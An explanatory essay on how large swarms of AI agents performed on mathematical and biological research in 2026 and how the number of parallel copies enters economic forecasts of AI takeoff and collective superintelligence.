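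The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. Keeping the groups apart at first made it less likely that they would all pursue the same idea, and the new prompts let each group use what the others had found. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

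The agents finished the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, an older model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

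### The scale of the run

| | Whole group | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | at most 880,000 hours, or about 100 years | at most 88 hours |
| Tokens written | about 130 billion | about 13 million |
| Messages sent | 2.7 million | about 270 |

The figure of 100 agent-years is an upper limit, because OpenAI moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes partway through. If the Euler run began with the first agents and the full group of 10,000 started only when that run ended, the full group worked for about 38 hours, or 43 agent-years. The averages for tokens and messages are also rough, because the totals may include other groups that worked on the problem.

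The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, so they seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work. An agent could hardly have read all 2.7 million messages. If a message averaged 100 tokens, that would have meant reading 270 million tokens, about twenty times as many as each agent wrote.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated in Quanta Magazine that the run cost several million dollars, which is not much for a large research programme. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent, which is consistent with Bubeck's estimate.

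The clearest benefit of the large group was that it saved time. Even if 100 agents could have found the proof with the same total number of tokens, they would have needed about a year at the same speed per agent.

### Why the Euler run does not give a scaling curve

The Euler run used at most 5,000 agent-hours, and the Navier–Stokes run used up to 176 times as many. This comparison doesn't show how capability scales with the number of agents, because that would require the same task at several group sizes, and the two runs were on different tasks. It also isn't clear how to compare the tasks' difficulty, because removing viscosity makes blowup easier to produce, but doing without an outside force makes it harder.

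The starting points also differed, because the Navier–Stokes agents already had the Euler solution. Some of the Navier–Stokes work also used a later version of the model. OpenAI chose the size of each group, so the numbers don't show how many agents each problem required.

### How much did the number of agents matter?

A single success says little about how many agents were necessary. Suppose that a group of 100 agents, with the same model and the same starting material, had some chance of finding the proof in the time available. If the 10,000 agents had worked as 100 such groups, independently of each other, their chance of success would have been:

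| Chance for one group of 100 | Chance that at least one of 100 groups succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |

The result would be unsurprising whether a group of 100 agents had a 50% chance of success or a 1% chance. In the first case, most of the 10,000 agents were unnecessary, while in the second, success depended on the extra agents. The agents also shared ideas, which could have made them more likely to succeed than 100 separate groups of 100, or less likely if they all followed the same bad lead.

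Several other things could explain much of the success. The model was new and, according to OpenAI, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. People chose the problem, divided up its versions, moved agents to it when it looked promising and passed insights between groups. The problem may also have been close to being solved. In mid-August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Claude and Codex to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

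OpenAI's later results suggest that its models could often do new mathematics with far less computing power than they used on Navier–Stokes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Spending as much on each as on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $4.6 billion at the same prices, so most of them almost certainly took much smaller runs. The problems were probably easier too, so the results don't show that a small group of agents could have solved Navier–Stokes.

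OpenAI could test this by running the same model from the same starting material with 100 agents and again with 1,000, which would add only about 11% to the cost of a run with 10,000. It would need to repeat the comparison on many problems, because one success or failure at each size could easily be luck.

### A smaller swarm with better records

Anthropic has published much more detail about a smaller run. In August 2026, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The conjecture is that certain zeros of a function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line. Claude did not prove it in this run, but it raised the minimum proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*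 (2026).

An orchestrator launched about 60 agents. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude wrote from the run's logs, sorts them by what they turned out to contribute:

| Contribution | Agents |
|---|---|
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Work useful to the paper but not part of the proof | 6 |
| Separate results and tools | 7 |
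| Checking | 13 |
| Writing the paper or reviewing the literature | 2 |

The core ideas came one after the other. One agent failed to construct a mathematical object but identified the obstacle. Twelve hours later, the orchestrator noticed that this obstacle might be useful and gave it to another agent. In three and a half hours, that agent found that the suggested approach failed, but that reversing it proved that at least half the zeros lie on the line. Another agent started from that proof and took about three hours to find the key idea for reaching two thirds. More agents might have noticed sooner that the obstacle was useful, but even a thousand could not have taken this last step before the one-half proof existed.

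About ten days earlier, Anthropic had run roughly 1,000 short-lived agents on the same problem. The agents left a list of 106 ideas that had survived their own tests, but none was a partial proof, and Anthropic traces nothing in the final argument to them. The later agents used the list to avoid repeating failures. The two runs show that many shallow attempts can achieve less than fewer deep ones, but they are not a fair test of 60 agents against 1,000, because the later agents worked in more depth and the staff member kept encouraging the orchestrator to continue.

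The two sessions used 31 million tokens in total, about as many as two or three of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote on average.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The number of agents involved is unclear, so we can't tell from the proof whether a large swarm was necessary. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes a close collaboration. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then took the argument much further than he had expected. The advances he lists run from 6 October to 16 November, so the work took weeks even with an expert choosing the direction.

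The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and several independent checkers had confirmed it by the next day. Many agents can share the work of writing such a large formal proof. In an earlier project, for example, Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. The agents finished in 11 days and proved 30,300 smaller theorems, 29,500 of which went into the final proof.

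So 97% of the theorems were useful, while half the agents in the August run on the Riemann hypothesis produced nothing that Anthropic used. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 30,300 theorems don't include failed attempts. But agents working from a known proof can see which parts they need and work on many of them at once. Agents looking for a new proof have to find out which parts are worth working on.

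People still have work to do even after a perfect computer check. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said he trusted the computer's check of the Riemann proof but did not yet understand the proof. The readable version of the Navier–Stokes proof also took much longer than the 88-hour search. Its second half, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), appeared in November.

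### Research without a proof checker

In October 2026, OpenAI, Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI used a large swarm of agents to look for clues about diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, according to OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. Lean cannot check the answers to this kind of problem. The data came from about 7.7 million mouse brain cells in which scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The agents analysed the cells' responses, searched the scientific literature and suggested explanations that scientists could test.

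EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the swarm of 1,946 agents finished in 32 minutes. That is about 1,040 agent-hours, or about 43 days of work for a single agent. The number of agents almost exactly matched the number of disrupted genes, which suggests that the job divided naturally into separate parts. PerturbAI estimates that people would have needed several months to a year, but it did not test this.

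In a blind comparison, experts preferred the swarm's explanations to a single agent's 75% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is some evidence that the swarm wrote better reports and didn't just write them faster. But experts can prefer an explanation that turns out to be wrong, and if the single agent had a much smaller computing budget, that could explain part of the preference.

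Lean can check a proof with little computation, but in biology someone has to do an experiment to test each lead. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 leads a year and one lead in ten is right. It will confirm about two a year whether the agents supply 2,000 leads or 200,000, unless the larger group of agents is also better at choosing which leads to test.

Gusev and Bernal Neira met a similar limit in their own research. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, along with papers and tools, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks, the swarms had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that checking everything would take them months.

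Amdahl's law implies that more agents would hardly help in that situation. If the agents take three weeks to produce the results and people take sixteen weeks to review them, the project takes nineteen weeks. Ten times as many agents would cut this to 16.3 weeks at best. They could instead produce ten times as many results in three weeks, but people would need about three years to review them. Agents can take over some of the reviewing, but copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors.

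## Parallel AI researchers in forecasts of AI progress

A developer can use copies of its own model to do AI research. The copies may find ways to make the next model better or cheaper to run, which would give the developer more and better researchers. How fast this loop could speed up AI progress depends partly on how much each extra researcher adds, which most forecasters represent with a single exponent, λ.

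### The growth equation

The equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

improvement per year = N^λ × A^(1 − β)

N is the number of researchers, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is N^λ/A^β. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless N^λ doubles too.

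λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Compared with one researcher, a larger group then supplies this much effort:

| Researchers (N) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 40 | 100 | 631 |

Forecasters disagree about which column to use. Tom Davidson used 0.7 in his 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from helping researchers to far surpassing them. The AI Futures Model, a newer forecast, uses about 0.5. Some forecasters treat 0.4 as about the lowest plausible value, but one critic of Davidson's model tried 0.1.

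Historical data mainly give the ratio of λ to β, so they don't settle the value of either. If progress has been steady while the number of researchers grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, which makes the ratio about 1, but λ and β could both be 0.7 or both be 0.4.

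If the number of researchers suddenly rises a hundredfold and stays there, λ has a large effect on how abruptly progress speeds up, even with the ratio fixed. Progress is at first 25 times as fast if both numbers are 0.7, and 6.3 times as fast if both are 0.4. Because the ratio is the same, progress in both cases slows to its old pace once algorithms are 100 times as efficient. By the equation, getting there takes about 1.2 years in the first case and 1.9 years in the second, compared with 4.2 years at the old pace.

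### Why human estimates may mislead

Estimates of λ mostly come from people, and copies differ from people in ways that could make λ either higher or lower.

When a field grows quickly, employers bid up salaries and hire less able researchers. Suppose a lab doubles its research budget, but salaries rise by 25%, so the number of researchers grows by a factor of only 1.6. If the true λ is 0.7, progress becomes 1.39 times as fast. An economist who compared progress with spending would conclude that λ is 0.47. Copies of a model are all equally able and have no salaries to bid up, so an estimate made this way would be too low for them.

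Copies are also more likely to have the same ideas, which would make λ lower. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have developed quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He thinks developers could eventually make copies more varied than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

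Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model of this problem from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In this model, improving an algorithm is like picking apples from a tree. A robot picks every apple up to a certain height, which leaves none for a second robot of the same height. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms that would take a professional about a week to find, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth of improvements. On a single algorithm, λ for identical copies could therefore be close to zero once the first few have finished.

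The *Agensh* experiment, in which agents rebuilt the document converter pandoc, gives a rough estimate of λ for copies. It took 128 agents about a third as long as 8 agents to pass 30% of the tests. Sixteen times as many agents were thus about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. The estimate comes from only one program, and the experimenters checked progress only every half-hour. Rebuilding known software is also easier to divide among agents than research, where nobody knows in advance which parts will be useful.

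### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, each with the same skills as that person but thinking 30 times as fast. The copies ran on separate chips, and the company's computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

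Thirty copies at 30 times the speed do 900 times as much thinking. The penalty for working in parallel applies to the number of copies but not to their speed, so the effective increase is 30 × 30^λ. That is 324 times if λ is 0.7 and 117 times if it is 0.4. Other ways of getting 900 times the thinking give very different results:

| Arrangement | Effective increase, λ = 0.7 | Effective increase, λ = 0.4 |
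|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 117 | 15 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 324 | 117 |
| One copy at 900 times human speed | 900 | 900 |

Faster copies also finish serial steps sooner. A developer can usually run fewer of them on the same chips, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the speed is still worthwhile as long as the number of copies falls by less than three quarters. A low λ therefore limits a developer less if its chips can run copies that think much faster than people.

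The researchers expected nothing like a 117-fold speedup:

| Researcher | One large project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times as fast | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times as fast, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times as fast | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 or 4 |
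| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 |

Lowering λ cannot explain these answers. Even if λ were zero, so that 30 copies did no more than one, their speed alone would make research 30 times as fast, but the highest estimate for overall progress was 20 times. The researchers must have had another limit in mind, and most of them named the time that experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

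The researchers disagreed about how far better thinking could get round this. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating all bugs would make experiments 5% faster, while researchers 3 and 4 thought it would make them two to five times as fast. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Coding time often limits small experiments, so cheap labour would allow many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. For example, one researcher said that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3.

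The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, so the sample is probably unrepresentative. These people also gave their estimates before coding agents were very useful. Their argument about computing power has held up better than their estimates, because even a faster researcher has to wait for training runs to finish.

### Labour and experiment compute

How much the wait matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

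research output = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is the computing power available for experiments, and L is effective labour after applying λ. Both are set to 1 today. The equal weights are only for illustration. The closer ρ is to zero, the more easily extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of E × L. If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling however much labour there is.

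With E fixed at 1, output grows as follows:

| Effective labour (L) | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 22 | 2.0 |
| No limit | no limit | 88 | 2.0 |

The middle column uses the AI Futures Model's median estimate of ρ. With a λ of 0.5, 10,000 times as many copies supply 100 times the effective labour, which makes research 6.7 times as fast. If ρ is −1, the same increase in copies only doubles research speed.

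The evidence is too weak to choose between these columns. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate ρ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive. The AI Futures Model's 90% range for the effect of unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the current rate of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They suggest that a lab could measure ρ directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Using AI agents as the labour would make the test cheaper. A lab could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

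### A ceiling on useful copies

The formula N^λ also has no ceiling. Even with a λ of 0.1, a large enough N gives any speed. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

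In his model, the scarcer of two things limits research:

effective research = min(raw research inputs, parallelization technology)

Raw inputs include researchers and chips. Parallelization technology is anything that lets them work at the same time, such as simulators that test many factory layouts at once, or software like Anthropic's agent teams. If a lab's tools let it use only 1,000 researchers productively, running 10,000 copies achieves no more than running 1,000.

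In AI research, this ceiling comes from the serial depth of training runs and experiments and from the difficulty of coordinating researchers. Copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Raising it further would be a separate research problem.

This complicates the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. If so, a lab that automated its research could run enough extra copies after each improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Trammell agrees that this comparison is informative, but the extra copies help only if the lab can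 use them.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one take twice as much effective research, but also lets the lab run three times as many copies. What happens then depends on how much the lab's ability to use copies in parallel grows with each doubling, if it has no spare capacity at the start:

| Growth in usable copies per doubling | Time taken by successive doublings |
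|---|---|
| 3 times or more | 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months |
| 2.5 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |

These rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the first, parallelization technology keeps up with the number of copies, so the conventional result holds. In the second, it falls behind, and the explosion still happens but more slowly. If the pattern continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within three years in the first case and within five in the second. In the third, progress is steady and never accelerates by itself, even though the lab has automated all its research and has more copies than it can use.

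*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a related limit that extra copies cannot remove. A better idea speeds up research only after the lab has built it into a new model and put that model to work. If each gain leads to 1.5 times as much further gain in the next model, and a new model takes six months, gains can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months. More research within each cycle brings the lab closer to that rate but not past it. To go faster, the lab would have to shorten the cycle or get more out of each one.

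Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is or claim that it will necessarily delay an explosion. Chai's simulated searches for better training recipes provide a rough figure, since a swarm couldn't finish them much more than 30 times as fast as one agent. With a λ of 0.5, the N^λ formula gives a 30-fold speedup at 900 agents and keeps rising, so it would overstate the benefit of any larger swarm on such a search.

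Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how many AI agents can usefully work on a problem in parallel. A lab would give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. The lab could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes. Fixing the period matters because progress also slows when the easy ideas run out, and a forecaster might mistake that for a failure to work in parallel.

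Past improvements to NanoGPT could also provide evidence. If each improvement works without the others, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If most work only on top of earlier ones, they probably had to be found one after another, and extra researchers would have saved much less time.

### What takeoff models assume

Davidson's 2023 model included the exponent but not a ceiling like Trammell's. The post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* tests how much the exponent matters. With Davidson's best-guess settings and an exponent of 0.7, full automation came in 2040. Lowering the exponent to 0.1 delayed it by five years. With more aggressive settings, full automation came in 2027, and the same change delayed it by two years.

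These delays are fairly short for such an extreme change. An exponent of 0.1 makes 10,000 researchers worth only 2.5, as the table above shows. The delays were probably short because growing investment in chips drives much of the progress in the model regardless of the exponent. The exponent should matter more after full automation, when the number of researchers can rise much faster than it ever has.

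Davidson's newer work, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the economy. It models several research sectors that improve each other, and economic growth that funds more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time. Bottlenecks did not change this result if task automation advanced fast enough.

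Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses ranges instead of single values for the uncertain numbers and runs many simulations. Its range for the total efficiency gain before software reaches its limits is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or about 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. According to Trammell, none of the models forecasters used before his included parallelization technology.

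The AI Futures Model treats parallel labour in more detail. It adds up the coding work of people and AI, raises the total to the power of about 0.5, and combines the result with experiment compute using a ρ of −0.155. It then multiplies by research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. An important milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the median case, AI multiplies the company's coding labour by 32 at that point, which the penalty for working in parallel reduces to an effective 5.7.

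The AI Futures Project revised its model in its update for the second quarter of 2026. The model now simulates the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better AI. This delay, which is the kind Burtsev describes, makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters also allowed for serial bottlenecks that the model might lack, by giving each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the step from Automated Coder to an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

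The update also raised some estimates of how quickly research taste improves. In the model, neither λ nor the shortage of computing power reduces the effect of taste, so a lab that chooses experiments twice as well learns twice as much from the same chips. In some simulations, improvements in taste are enough to keep progress accelerating without more copies.

*TasteVal* (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experiment compute as the best human expert attempt on each task. For recent models, the advantage doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

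That rate is close to what Cunningham and colleagues think would make progress self-sustaining. They roughly estimate that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%. On their scale, the threshold is 0.154 per point, and doubling every 4.6 points is a rate of 0.151 (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.6). In a lab where AI chose all the experiments and research money went on nothing else, better taste would nearly reach the threshold without extra copies. But real labs still spend a lot on people, who make most of the important choices, and eight tasks may not represent the rest of AI research.

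### What the labs report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents up to August 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Willison reads the company's chart as showing a median of about $50 a day in April, so the median rose about twelvefold in four months. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days.

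If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have had the labour of 4.1 times as many researchers. With a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, that would amount to 2 to 2.7 times the effort. The real figure could be lower, because agents still needed a lot of supervision. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

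It is much harder to tell how much faster the research went. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than it did then. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures like these, because the parts of the job that agents cannot do will take up more of the time.

OpenAI also describes an episode consistent with a backlog of experiments. In August, new security rules made it harder to experiment with its Astra model. Within a week, the computing power used for one type of Astra training fell by 59%, and researchers had moved about 85% of the freed computing power to experiments with other models, so they must have had other experiments ready to run. Extra agents would have added to that queue unless they were better than people at deciding which experiments to leave out.

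At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) estimated how much this could speed up research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half, a formula with ρ = 0 gives a speedup of √8, or 2.8 times. But that formula assumes researchers can substitute plentiful code for other work, for example by running many simple experiments instead of thinking hard about one. If they can't, Amdahl's law applies, and the speedup is 1.8 times. Either figure would be too high if much of the extra code is less valuable than the code people used to write.

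Estimates from surveying people or timing their work vary just as widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because the most enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4 times. One of the project's forecasters settled on 2 times for coding alone, and the effect on AI progress as a whole should be smaller.

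### How to model the number of copies

A forecaster can combine these effects in one formula:

research speed = T × (½E^ρ + ½(s × M^λ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

M is the number of copies that can work together productively, which is the lower of the number the lab can run and the ceiling. s is how fast each copy works, E is experiment compute, and T is how well the copies choose experiments. All of these are relative to the lab's current human staff, so M is 10 if the lab can use ten copies for every researcher it has now.

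Suppose a lab can run 100 copies for every researcher and each copy works five times as fast as a person. Simply multiplying these gives a 500-fold speedup. But suppose the lab's tools let it use only 20 copies per researcher. If λ is 0.5, ρ is −0.155 and nothing else changes, research is only 3.9 times as fast as before. The lab could then try to improve one thing at a time:

| Change | Research speed |
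|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| Run twice as many copies | 3.9 |
| Use twice as many copies productively | 4.5 |
| Run each copy twice as fast | 5.1 |
| Double experiment compute | 6.0 |
| Choose experiments twice as well | 7.9 |

The exact figures depend on the made-up inputs, but the ranking shows why a forecast shouldn't combine copies, speed and quality into a single number of "AI researchers". Running more copies helps least here because the lab has already reached its ceiling on copies per researcher. If that ceiling were 1,000, doubling the copies would help, but still less than doubling the speed.

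Forecasts need separate estimates of the number of AI copies and the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the two in a model where some tasks always remain for people. More copies increase output on the tasks that AI can already do, but they don't enable AI to do any of the tasks left to people. A lab with a million copies could therefore still have to wait for a few people to decide what to work on.

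Models also improve faster than most forecasts of copy numbers allow for. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch index is worth 0.15 to 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies. The AI Futures Project puts current progress at about 15 points a year. At that rate, a year of progress is equivalent to running 9 to 90 times as many copies of the old model. The conversion from index points to copies is very uncertain because it combines two older studies that used different tasks and models. It also covers only the amount of work done, and if the old model cannot do a task, it may still fail however many copies are run. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Trammell suggests that developers may use their extra chips to run larger models, which would avoid the problem of dividing work among many small ones.

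λ should vary by task and by year. It may be close to 1 when agents look for security flaws in separate projects, and close to 0 when each step depends on the last. It can be negative when agents disrupt each other's work. Training could raise it, as it did for the small teams that learned to share information and divide up a maze. A forecaster could start with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for research as a whole and narrow it as evidence comes in. Developers could provide that evidence by testing each new model on the same research problem with eight agents and then with 128.

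## Could a superintelligent collective come before a superintelligent individual?

A developer could reach superintelligence by training one model that far surpasses people, or by running enough copies of a weaker model that the group far surpasses them. Which would happen first depends on what counts as superintelligence. Extra copies mainly increase the amount of work a system can do, but some definitions require work that no number of people could do.

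### Where to set the bar

*Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member would alone. This is a low standard, since two agents could meet it by catching each other's arithmetic mistakes, without being superintelligent. Adding agents doesn't guarantee that a group will meet even this standard, because they may work separately and never read each other's work.

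Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a far higher bar for superintelligence. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person at most intellectual tasks. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI should reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to old technology because they could otherwise build an ASI to solve the problem.

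A swarm of millions of copies counts as one ASI under this definition if it performs well enough. Other bars are harder to reach with numbers alone:

| What the system must do | Could copies of a human-level model manage it? |
|---|---|
| Beat its own best member | Yes, wherever cooperation helps |
| Beat any existing organisation in many fields | Probably, on work they can divide |
| Beat tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, in a tenth of the time | Possibly, with enough copies |
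| Do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all | Probably not |

Bostrom calls the last of these quality superintelligence. An individual model might reach it and still fail the test Genewein and colleagues propose, because one copy may be too slow to do that much work in a year.

### Why a collective might come first

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models trained on more data, new kinds of algorithms, AI that improves AI, and groups of AGIs. A developer could follow several at once. The group route matters most if individual models stop improving at about the human level while computing power keeps growing.

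In one example, a developer can run only 1,000 AGIs at first. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, then grows tenfold every year. The developer can run 10,000 copies after one year. After five years, it can run 100 million copies, or 1 million at a hundred times the speed.

The tenfold figure combines three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3, which multiply to 11.25. The figure for algorithmic efficiency comes largely from the falling cost of training a model to a given standard, and the cost of running one may fall at a different rate. Without gains in algorithmic efficiency, 1,000 copies would become about 740,000 in five years. But Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold each year, which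 would turn 1,000 copies into more than 100 million in under four years.

A lab that can train the same model for a third of the cost would normally spend the savings on a better one, so it is slightly odd to assume that models keep getting cheaper but never better. For the collective to come first by a wide margin, something would have to block better models but not cheaper ones.

Genewein and colleagues discuss one candidate, which they call the abstraction barrier. On this hypothesis, a model trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw observation. They think a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, even if it had as much text as today's models. They suggest that a collective might still become superintelligent if this barrier kept every individual at the human level. That may be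 true for many tasks, but if no copy can form a new concept, it is hard to see how 100 million copies could. Groups of human experts do form new concepts, so the collective would then fail that part of the test.

The copies would have some advantages over a human organisation. A developer can copy an AI's memory along with its code, so the developer could train one specialist and run a million of them. Copies that share weights might also pool what they learn. Training turns experience into small adjustments to the weights, and a developer could average the adjustments from many copies and apply the result to all of them. Pooling has limits, since a model trained only on a record of another agent's decisions may not learn to make good decisions itself.

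Genewein and colleagues also expect copies to need less hierarchy, because an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. That seems plausible for a few thousand employees. But if 100 million employees each sent a 100-token message, the chief executive would have to read 10 billion tokens. It could have copies of itself read and summarise the messages, but those copies would form a layer of middle management.

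### A hundred million copies against 30,000 experts

The N^λ formula for research effort gives a rough idea of what such a large group could do. Let 30,000 people stand for "tens of thousands", and suppose that each copy works as well and as fast as one of the experts. With a λ of 0.4 for both groups, the copies outnumber the experts 3,333 to one but supply only

(100,000,000 / 30,000)^0.4 ≈ 26

times as much effort. This is still more than the factor of 10 that the definition asks for. A low λ hurts the copies less than one might expect, because it penalises the human group too. At 0.4, the 30,000 experts supply only 62 times the effort of one expert.

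| λ | Effort of 100 million copies relative to 30,000 experts | Copies needed for ten times the experts' effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 300 trillion |
| 0.3 | 11 | 65 million |
| 0.4 | 26 | 9.5 million |
| 0.5 | 58 | 3 million |
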